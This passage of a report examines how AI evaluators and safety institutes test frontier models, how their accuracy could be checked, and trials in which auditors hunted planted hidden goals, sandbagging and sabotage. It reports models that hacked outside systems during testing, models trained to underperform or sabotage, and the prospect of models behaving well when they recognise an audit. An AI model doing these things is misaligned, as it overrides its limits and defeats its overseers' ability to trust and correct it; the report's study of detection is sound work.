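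OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both face audits, also supported the Illinois bill. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and proposed that governments require independent evaluation and explore licences for evaluators. It also proposed public or pooled funding so that evaluators need not depend on any one developer, whereas the Illinois Act does not change who pays for audits.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven members of a state commission could have the expertise to oversee auditors' methods in health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Legislators then dropped the commission, but the Government Operations Agency now has to judge applicants from the same range of fields. Working groups of AI engineers and safety experts will advise the agency, and some of the engineers will come from the companies that verifiers assess.

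A licence improves an auditor's work only if the auditor has a real chance of losing it for bad work, and the Gujarat auditors faced little risk of that. Public complaints are a poor way to find faults that the audit missed.

The most serious fear is that developers will receive legal protection based on weak checks. The first version of SB 813 offered such protection. A private body designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) says developers would have received civil immunity for harms that a certified model caused. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", an affirmative defence against certain claims. Supporters saw it as a way to encourage developers to submit to outside scrutiny without the state forcing them to. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach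 to AI safety* welcomed the voluntary approach but urged caution about who would certify that companies were making a genuine effort.

The danger depends on how many faults the certifier misses. In the earlier example of 100 models, the better evaluator wrongly cleared 3 and the weaker one 24. If each clean report brought legal immunity, the weaker evaluator would extend it to eight times as many faulty models. Developers would also have a reason to prefer the weaker evaluator.

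SB 813 as enacted gives developers far less legal protection. A developer sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit done under a standard identified by the agency, but the law treats the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The plaintiff can challenge the audit's quality and ask how often the auditor misses serious faults, which California doesn't require the auditor to know.

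## What do AI safety institutes test, and who checks their work?

Safety institutes test frontier models mostly by agreement with developers. In Britain and the United States, a developer doesn't have to act on the results. Neither country's institute accredits private evaluators. Institutes have compared their work in three joint exercises, but these were meant to improve methods, not to measure how often an institute misses a fault.

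### What the British institute tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tested models since it was founded in November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written under the earlier name, describes tests both before and after release. These cover chemical, biological and cyber misuse, manipulation of users, autonomous action and the strength of a model's safeguards. Developers give access voluntarily, and it can be brief, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

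The institute planned its tests in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they produce worrying or surprising results, staff spend one or two weeks on manual work. The most thorough tier can take several weeks and includes expert attacks on the model and experiments that compare people working with and without it.

This saves scarce staff time, but a danger that the automated tests miss may never reach the experts. If the automated tests flagged 60% of dangerous abilities and the later tiers confirmed 95% of those, the institute would catch only 57% overall. UK AISI acknowledges that the light automated tests have low accuracy and treats their false negative rate as unresolved.

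The institute also considered the science too young for an evaluation to certify a model as safe. The institute gives developers feedback they can use to strengthen their safeguards, but a developer that disagrees can release the model anyway.

### What the American bodies test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce, signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that remain unreleased, but doesn't name the models.

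Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. NIST describes any resulting product changes as voluntary.

In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a large role as well. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section. It also disclaims any authority to require a licence or prior approval for a model, according to Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

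According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director helps set a classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the models go to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

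The administration finalised the tests by 3 August, but an official gave no immediate details of how it would measure or report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret in September. The administration has since refused to give key documents to a non-profit that sued for them, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

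Developers may be under more pressure than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the NSA's recent efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

CAISI has become less open too. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers choose their tools. But secrecy also prevents outside scientists from finding mistakes in the tests.

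### Four possible roles

A government body can test models, set methods for other testers, accredit private evaluators, or supply the cases used to score evaluators. The table shows which of these roles each of five bodies has.

| Body | Tests models | Sets methods | Accredits private evaluators | Supplies cases for scoring evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | By agreement | In practice, through free testing software | No | None known |
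| CAISI | By agreement | Yes, as an official task | No, but a draft bill would let it license them | None known |
| NSA | By agreement | Sets a classified standard for hacking ability | No | None known |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Yes | In practice, through shared guides and instructions | No, a separate foundation plans to accredit testers | None known |
| EU AI Office | Under legal powers | Indirectly, through the Code of Practice | No | None known |

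NIST took a step towards supplying test cases in July 2026, when it unveiled a platform with exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers can't see the data, their models can't train on the answers. But grading an evaluator requires a model with a known fault, rather than the questions with known answers used to grade models.

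The main argument for letting one body both test models and judge other testers is expertise. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of those who work for governments are at the institutes. An institute may also have secure facilities and versions of models without safeguards, so it could repeat a private evaluator's work with little extra preparation. NIST also has experience accrediting laboratories in other fields.

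An institute that grades private evaluators may treat its own results as the right answers. Suppose it concludes that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, and an evaluator then correctly finds that it can. If the institute grades evaluators by whether they agree with its own report, it will mark this one down for finding a risk the institute missed. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill for access might also hesitate to approve an evaluator those developers dislike.

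The Federation of American Scientists makes a related objection to the NSA's role. The same official sets and applies the standard, so no outsider with the necessary expertise can catch errors. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as one run by Carnegie Mellon University, act as independent assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. This would take more time and money, but the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

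These centres don't depend on money from developers. But the ones the proposal relies on work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the government than of developers.

An institute could also build models with planted faults and leave a separate accreditation body to send them to evaluators, score the answers and decide the consequences. This would use the institute's knowledge without letting its past conclusions determine any evaluator's score.

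### Checking the institutes themselves

Legislators and public audit offices can check whether an institute spent its money properly or met its targets, much as they would for any other government body. To find out whether it missed a dangerous ability, they would need experts with access to the version of the model that the institute tested.

Scientists can check whatever an institute publishes, which sometimes reveals errors. UK AISI's summary of the third joint exercise, *International joint testing exercise*, states that an AI model called F became less accurate as testers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), states that this happened to model E and that F was largely unaffected. But like any file review, this kind of check can't reveal faults that the testers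 never looked for.

Comparing two institutes' results is another way to check their work. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published what they called joint results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they had run "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). It is hard to check one institute's results against another's when the two ran different tests.

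### The joint testing exercises

The international network of safety institutes has published three exercises in which members worked on the same models.

| | Pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | Results published February 2025 | Results published July 2025, full report January 2026 |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
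| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Several anonymised models |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking tasks | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking tasks |
| Who ran the models | The three leaders | Singapore and the UK, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |

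Canada and Kenya also took part in the second and third exercises. The United States contributed to the second but not to the third.

The pilot gives the clearest comparison between institutes. Singapore, Britain and the United States each gave the same model the same school maths problems. Singapore found that it solved 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the teams traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how long they let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

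The gap was larger on the reading test, for a different reason. On a scale that combines precision and completeness, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams had used basic instructions.

These scores measure the model under different conditions, so none of them is simply wrong. But in a safety test, an institute that tries only basic instructions could underestimate the danger if an attacker is willing to spend a week improving them.

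The second exercise compared human and automated judges. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, including requests for help with crimes, and Singapore ran them in all ten languages. An AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who knew the language judged it again. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human and automated judges disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the disputed answer began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the automated judge detected only the warning.

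The human judgements were also an imperfect reference. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer, and many languages had few reviewers. Laws varied by country too. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that it had expired in Canada in 2016.

Britain led a separate hacking strand in the same exercise. The tests used one set of 40 tasks in English and Korean, and about 13,000 prompts supplied by France, with ten attempts at each. Agreeing on the software and instructions beforehand saved time that testers had spent reconciling results in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025).

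The third exercise tested AI agents. In the fraud and data leak tests, two automated judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but some automated judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. The judges were usually too lenient, so an evaluator that relied on them alone would probably report agents as safer than they are.

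The AI Office was one of three members that ran the evaluations for the hacking tasks, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The three agreed on a baseline, then each varied different settings. The choice of task set mattered most. Model E solved about two thirds of the tasks in one public set and about a tenth in another. If one evaluator used only the first set and another used only the second, they could reach very different views of the same model.

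Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network. Korea and Singapore have continued to test together, checking whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office tasks, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). In a later paper, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) again warn that automated and human judgements may differ because people interpret a task and its context differently.

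### How the exercises differ from a laboratory comparison

In the pilot, the institutes tested the same model, much as laboratories compare their results on the same blood sample. This revealed errors that each institute might have missed alone and showed which details testers have to agree on in advance.

But nobody knew what percentage the model would have scored in a flawless test. The maths problems had correct answers, but these showed only whether the model had solved each one. Singapore's team looked for a bug because its score was unusually low. If all three teams had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

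The institutes also worked together too closely for a fair test of each one's skill. Their experts met every week and helped debug one another's code. In a fair test, each institute would have submitted its result before seeing the others', and Singapore's score would have stayed at 89.9%.

The exercises had no pass mark, and a poor result had no formal consequences. This probably made it easier for institutes to share their mistakes, which was useful in such a young field. A penalty might have led Singapore to withhold its code. But without scores on known faults, a government cannot measure how reliable a clean report from its own institute is.

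Some members did too little testing to be judged on it. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of ten institutes across the three exercises and found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of them. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The records don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles or lacked the means to do more.

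### When the test environment is wrong

Some errors in the third exercise came from the agents' computer environment. One task told agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the environment couldn't reach, and both agents failed every time. Seah and colleagues searched the records for signs of such problems and found them in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable agent might have found a way around these problems, but the scores may still have understated these agents' abilities.

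In the summer of 2026, some testers made the opposite mistake and gave models too much access. By 9 September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models broke into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their environment was real.

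CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google did too. UK government testers reported another incident involving a Claude model, so public evaluators also face the problem.

Not all of these cases can be counted as errors by outside evaluators. Developers run many tests themselves and hire other firms for some of them, so knowing which model was involved isn't enough to tell who set up the test environment. Responsibility is clearer for some incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which its models took unintended actions on real websites during its own evaluations and internal use. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Investigating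 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Rozen reports that Trump ordered the White House's tests in June, before the companies' disclosures, so the tests were not a response to the breaches.

These incidents show that well-resourced testers can be wrong about something as basic as whether a model is connected to the internet. We can't tell from them how often evaluators miss faults. The owner of a hacked system may notice the intrusion, but a dangerous ability that a test misses can go unnoticed for years.

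An accreditation body could check this part of an evaluator's work directly, because the right answer is known in advance. Before a test meant to be isolated, an assessor could ask the evaluator to show that nothing inside the test environment can reach the outside world. Seah and colleagues recommend a similar check to avoid the opposite error, by confirming that an agent could complete every task before treating failures as evidence about the model.

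## How can an AI evaluator's performance be tested, and what have trials shown?

An organiser can score an evaluator against known answers. If the evaluator measures something, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions, the organiser compares the evaluator's figure with a reference value. If the evaluator searches for faults, the organiser gives it some models with known faults and some without, then counts the faults it finds, misses and wrongly reports. Researchers have run several of these fault-finding trials on AI auditors since 2025. In one, the auditor classified all five models correctly, while in another, a team got four out of five wrong.

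### Comparing a measurement with a reference value

For numerical results, organisers often use the z-score, one of the measures listed in IUPAC's *proficiency testing*, an entry in the international chemistry union's dictionary:

z = (reported value − reference value) / allowed spread

The allowed spread is a standard deviation that reflects how much the organiser expects competent laboratories to differ. A z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score more than 2 from zero is questionable, and one more than 3 from zero is unsatisfactory.

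Suppose an organiser sends evaluators a model that fails 50% of a set of safety tests, and allows a spread of 6 percentage points. One evaluator reports a failure rate of 34%. Its z-score is (34 − 50) / 6, or about −2.7, which counts as questionable. The minus sign means the evaluator made the model look safer than it is.

*水中氟化物的测定能力验证工作计划*, the plan for a 2024 test of laboratories that measure fluoride in water in Jiangsu province, China, uses the same limits. Under the plan, a questionable result counts as a fail, so the evaluator in the example would have to find the cause and correct it. Each laboratory analyses two samples with different fluoride concentrations, which makes passing by luck less likely.

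For AI, the spread has to allow for chance, because a model can answer differently each time. If a model fails half the time, an evaluator that makes only 25 attempts has a 23% chance of measuring a failure rate that is off by more than 12 percentage points, however careful it is. With 200 attempts, the chance is below 0.1%. An organiser should therefore fix the number of attempts as well as the spread.

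The organiser also needs a trustworthy reference value. Jiangsu's method uses the median of the participants' results, which works when dozens of laboratories take part. With three or four AI evaluators, two that share a mistake could pull the median towards it. It would be safer to have a reference team run the test thousands of times with agreed settings. The safety institutes' joint exercises, which Adan and colleagues catalogued, compared figures of this kind but had no reference value or pass mark.

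### Testing whether an evaluator finds faults

In a detection test, evaluators receive model organisms mixed with sound models and must identify the faulty ones. Suppose ten of the models are faulty and an evaluator must find at least eight to pass. An evaluator with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass 93% of the time, while one with only a 60% chance would still pass by luck 17% of the time.

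If evaluators have to pass two tests, each on fresh models, 86% of good evaluators and 3% of weak ones pass both. The second test removes most of the weak evaluators that passed the first, but it also fails more of the good ones. Those could still qualify if retakes were allowed.

If every model in the test were faulty, an evaluator could score ten out of ten by reporting a fault in each one. To prevent this, the organiser could add ten sound models and allow no more than two false alarms. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has about a 5% chance of finding at least eight of the ten faults, but only a 0.3% chance of doing so while staying within the false-alarm limit. Participants must not know how many models are faulty, or they could adjust their answers to match that number.

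The Houston Forensic Science Center similarly sent its own analysts 317 disguised blood samples between 2015 and 2018, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*. Of these, 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained it at five concentrations, because a laboratory that correctly identifies a very high alcohol level may still misjudge one near the legal limit. A test of AI evaluators could likewise include faults that range from obvious to subtle. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes that auditors publish the smallest fault they can reliably detect and their false-alarm rate.

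### What trials of AI auditors found

In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave four teams a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three of the teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*), but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the exercise could not show how often they would report a hidden goal in a model that had none.

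People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Another agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to pick them out from its many suspicious conversations. Anthropic developed the first agent partly on the game it was tested on, so 42% may be too favourable.

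AuditBench has many more cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only talk to the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

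Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that read a model's internals helped with some models, but the best tools worked without that access. Some tools made the agent perform worse, because it followed misleading evidence instead of asking its own questions. Deeper access will therefore do little for an evaluator that doesn't know how to use it. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty.

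*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game in which a team of three or four people had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they scored lower in tests than they could. Two were sandbagging and three were sound, but the people who built the models could give the sound ones harmless oddities that might look suspicious.

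After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models. The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two correctly, according to the summary *Auditing games for sandbagging*. It identified the sandbagging model it had missed before and cleared one sound model, but it missed the sandbagging model it had identified earlier and still flagged two sound models. Classifying the models by coin toss would have got 2.5 right on average.

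Training a model on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it also improved some models that were not sandbagging. The team could therefore remove sandbagging more reliably than it could detect it. Removing it may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

A few weeks later, Anthropic reported a much better result on an easier test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with five models: three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and two sound ones. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would do that about 3% of the time.

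Working alone, the AI agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded conversations that exposed the other two, but its averages and overall summary did not reflect this evidence. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An accreditation body reviewing an evaluator's finished files could check whether anyone read the most suspicious records.

Only the builders of the British models were trying to defeat the auditors, so these two games do not show that Anthropic's auditor is five times as good as the British team. A catch rate applies to a particular kind of fault, and a certificate that gave one overall figure would hide this.

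*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find flaws in models that predict death or disability after a stroke, and found that false alarms were the main problem. The study used eight trained models and 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. GPT-6 Astra could see only the models' predictions and examined each model three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on the flawed copies. The three misses were all on the same model. Repeating the audit did not help, because the three runs on each model always agreed.

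It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, while Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10%. Most of the failures were real but tiny irregularities, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. That leaves about seven doubtful reports per audit for someone to investigate.

The company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also require auditors to judge a developer's own research. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill by giving 25 people records of AI safety projects, 10 of them honest and 12 sabotaged to produce a wrong conclusion. Auditors had 90 minutes of working time per project, with access to the code, the results, AI assistance and unlimited computing power to rerun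 experiments.

The human auditors did little better than chance. Given a random pair of projects, one sabotaged and one honest, their ratings would rank the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and that difference could be due to luck. They fully identified the planted flaw in 17% of cases, and no one found even part of 16 of the 33 flaws. Their performance improved only slightly between 30 and 90 minutes, and even that improvement is uncertain, though more time might have helped. The best AI auditors probably did better than the humans, even though they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws.

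Several auditors working separately found more than one auditor alone. With half marks for a partial diagnosis, a single human audit scored 22% on average, and pooling all the audits of a project raised this to 47%. The pooled score assumes that someone could tell the right diagnoses from the wrong ones. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the trial, where about half the projects were sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, 98 of every 100 accusations would be false.

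| Trial | Auditor | Cases | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hidden-goal game (2025) | Four teams | One faulty model | Three of four teams succeeded | Not tested |
| UK sandbagging game (2025) | One team | 2 faulty and 3 sound models | 1 of 2 in each phase | 3 of 3, then 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic's sabotage game (2026) | One researcher with an AI agent | 3 faulty and 2 sound models | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
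| AuditBench (2026) | AI agent | 56 faulty models | 35.5% of runs, or 58.0% with the best tool | Not tested |
| Stroke models (2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 24 faulty and 8 sound models | 96% of runs | 60% of checkable reports failed the check |
| Research sabotage (2026) | 25 people with AI assistance | 12 sabotaged and 10 honest projects | 51% of audits raised the alarm | 31% of audits raised the alarm |

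The percentages in the last row depend on how suspicious an auditor has to be before reporting sabotage. With a lower threshold, the auditors would have caught 82% of the sabotage but also flagged 73% of the honest projects.

These trials mainly compared methods and tools. Only Anthropic's sabotage game tested an audit process in regular use, but the company's own researcher carried out a lighter version of that process.

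### Does a scheme for AI evaluators exist?

No country appears to run a proficiency-testing scheme for AI evaluators. Chinese, Korean and English-language sources describe none, but one could be documented only in another language, such as Japanese.

China already has most of the administrative system needed to test evaluators. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *检验检测机构能力验证管理办法* (2023), market regulators compare laboratories' results to check whether the laboratories still meet the conditions of their approval. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *上海市市场监督管理局关于2025年检验检测机构能力验证结果的通报* (2026) reports that 456 of 494 entries in ten tests passed. The laboratories behind the other 38 had to correct their work, and the organisers confirmed the corrections by retesting or other means. The regulator also carried out 123 random site checks.

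These tests cover subjects such as food and electronics. The five subjects in the Fujian Administration for Market Regulation's *福建省市场监管局关于开展2026年度检验检测机构能力验证工作的通知* (2026) include drug residues in pork and the staff who sign off vehicle inspections, but not AI.

In June 2026 China issued a guideline on AI metrology, the science of measuring AI systems. *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026) presents the guideline as a response to problems such as opaque algorithms and a shortage of data. Regulators need agreed measurements before they can score laboratories on them, so the guideline may make it easier to set up a scheme for scoring laboratories.

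South Korea has a laboratory that tests AI systems against international standards, according to Asia Business Daily. This shows that a market for AI testing is forming there, but not how accurate the laboratory's results are.

The closest thing to a published score comes from a company that designed and marked its own test. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a provider of verification tools that ran 2,940 evaluations on cases with four kinds of fault. The company also ran 60 clean cases, with no false alarms, and lets outsiders repeat a sample of the checks. With only 60 clean cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. The test also did not include typical attacks on AI agents, such as hidden instructions in a web page.

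Organisers of AI tests would also need to be competent, and Kalkar and colleagues want them to follow ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for running proficiency tests. Building such a scheme can take a long time. The National Center for Clinical Laboratories, China's main organiser for medical laboratories, was founded in 1982 and first accredited as an organiser in 2009, according to its *2025 External Quality Assessment Programs in Laboratory Medicine* (2024). By 2022 this accreditation covered 429 kinds of test.

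### Evidence from pollution audits, crime laboratories and medicine

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that checking auditors can change what they report. Over two years, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had technicians repeat their measurements. They found that this arrangement made the auditors' reports more truthful and led the plants to cut their emissions.

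The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show what the repeat checks would have achieved alone. An AI regime that tested its evaluators but let developers keep choosing and paying them would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat.

Under the old arrangement, auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. A regulator can look for this pattern without repeating any measurements. If developers may release only models that score below 20% on a danger test, and an evaluator repeatedly reports scores of 18% or 19%, someone should repeat its tests.

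Crime laboratories provide the best example of blind testing. In 2016 the Houston Forensic Science Center extended its blind testing programme to forensic biology and fingerprints, so that it covered five sections. It said that analysts in every other American crime laboratory knew when they were taking a proficiency test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). By 2018 its analysts had completed 901 blind cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 of them as tests.

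The programme later covered six forensic disciplines. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that it will eventually yield the laboratory's error rate in each one. American judges can consider a method's error rate when they decide whether to admit evidence. A court or insurer relying on an AI audit would have a similar use for the auditor's error rate.

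Houston's firearms examiners made no definite errors in 570 decisions, but they called the evidence inconclusive in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. A test organiser that counted only wrong answers would give them a perfect score. AI evaluators could protect their scores in the same way by not reaching a conclusion about difficult models, so an organiser should report how often they do this.

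American law requires clinical laboratories to take proficiency tests. In most of these, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year and must get at least four right each time. A laboratory that fails two of three rounds faces sanctions and can lose the right to perform the clinical test involved.

A single round of five samples is a weak test, since a laboratory that is right only 60% of the time still has a 34% chance of passing. Over three rounds, that laboratory has a 74% chance of failing at least two, compared with 2% for a laboratory that is right 90% of the time. Small tests can therefore separate good laboratories from bad ones if the organiser repeats them and adds up the results. But laboratories know when these samples arrive, and the blood-lead study described earlier found far more unacceptable results when the samples were disguised.

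### Would such tests work for AI?

Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Researchers usually add them to a finished model with a narrow set of examples, which can leave traces that make them easier to find, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a deliberately trained fault may be harder to find than an accidental one. A score on planted faults could therefore be too high or too low.

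A poor score on easy faults would still be informative, since an evaluator that misses an undisguised saboteur deserves little trust when it reports no sabotage. A high score is weaker evidence, because the evaluator might only be good at finding planted faults. Organisers can reduce this doubt by creating faults in several ways. They could also include older models with natural faults that the developer discovered after release but hasn't yet made public.

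The answer an evaluator is graded against may itself be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from a smaller version of AuditBench. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to questions meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model did. Only seven passed. An evaluator that found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been marked down for a reasonable answer.

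Organisers can screen cases in this way before they use them. In the British game, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task once the builders switched the fault off. An evaluator may also find a real fault that nobody planted. Liu and Yang dealt with this by checking each report against the model, and a fair scheme would need a similar way for evaluators to appeal.

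Test cases also leak or become public. Anthropic has released a replication of the model from its 2025 game, which helps researchers but makes the model useless as a blind test. Knowing the types of flaw in advance can be enough to pass. Liu and Yang wrote a simple program that found all 24 flaws planted in the stroke models, but they had designed it for the three kinds of flaw used, and it might have missed a fourth kind.

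*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) discusses the same problem in tests of AI models. It recommends secret questions, either newly written or drawn from an encrypted reserve, but notes that producing a steady supply of good ones is extremely demanding. Scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare. An organiser of tests for evaluators could reuse the same few secret cases in every round so that results can be compared, and replace the rest.

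Since frontier evaluators have few clients and know them, a blind test would have to be disguised differently from Houston's. A developer could submit several versions of a new model, one of them with a planted fault. The evaluator would know that such a test was possible but not which version had the fault. The organiser would have to reveal the fault before the evaluator published its report, or the public would read about a danger that didn't exist. Even an announced test is useful, because an evaluator that fails when it knows it is being tested is unlikely to do better in routine work.

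Treutlein and colleagues warn that the model, too, could recognise an audit and behave well whenever it does. Real evaluators may encounter such a model, which is a reason to include one among the test cases.

Frontier conditions are difficult to reproduce. AuditBench and the British game used models based on Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model well behind the frontier. Anthropic's saboteur models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was only a few months old, but Anthropic could train them because it owned the model. An outside organiser would need a developer to train the faulty versions and give evaluators their normal level of access to them. To stop the developer from tipping off a favoured evaluator, the organiser could ask for more versions than it needs and keep its selection secret.

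Scores will go out of date quickly. An evaluator's catch rate may change suddenly when it replaces its AI agent with a newer one, since the best AI auditors in the research-sabotage trial scored far better than the weaker ones. Each score should therefore include a date and a list of the tools used, and an evaluator should retake the test after a major change. Retesting is easy for automated evaluators because an agent can repeat a test hundreds of times without remembering the answers.

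The time a test takes depends heavily on the method. The British team spent 240 person-hours on five models. At that rate, a test with ten faulty and ten sound models would take an evaluator 960 hours, or about six months of one person's time. Bowman needed only two hours to judge five models with an AI agent's help, and GPT-6 Astra took a median of 16 minutes per run on the much simpler stroke models. Several evaluators could share the cost of building the cases. Organisers could spread the work over time, as clinical laboratories do, but at five faulty models a year an evaluator would need two years to get through all ten.
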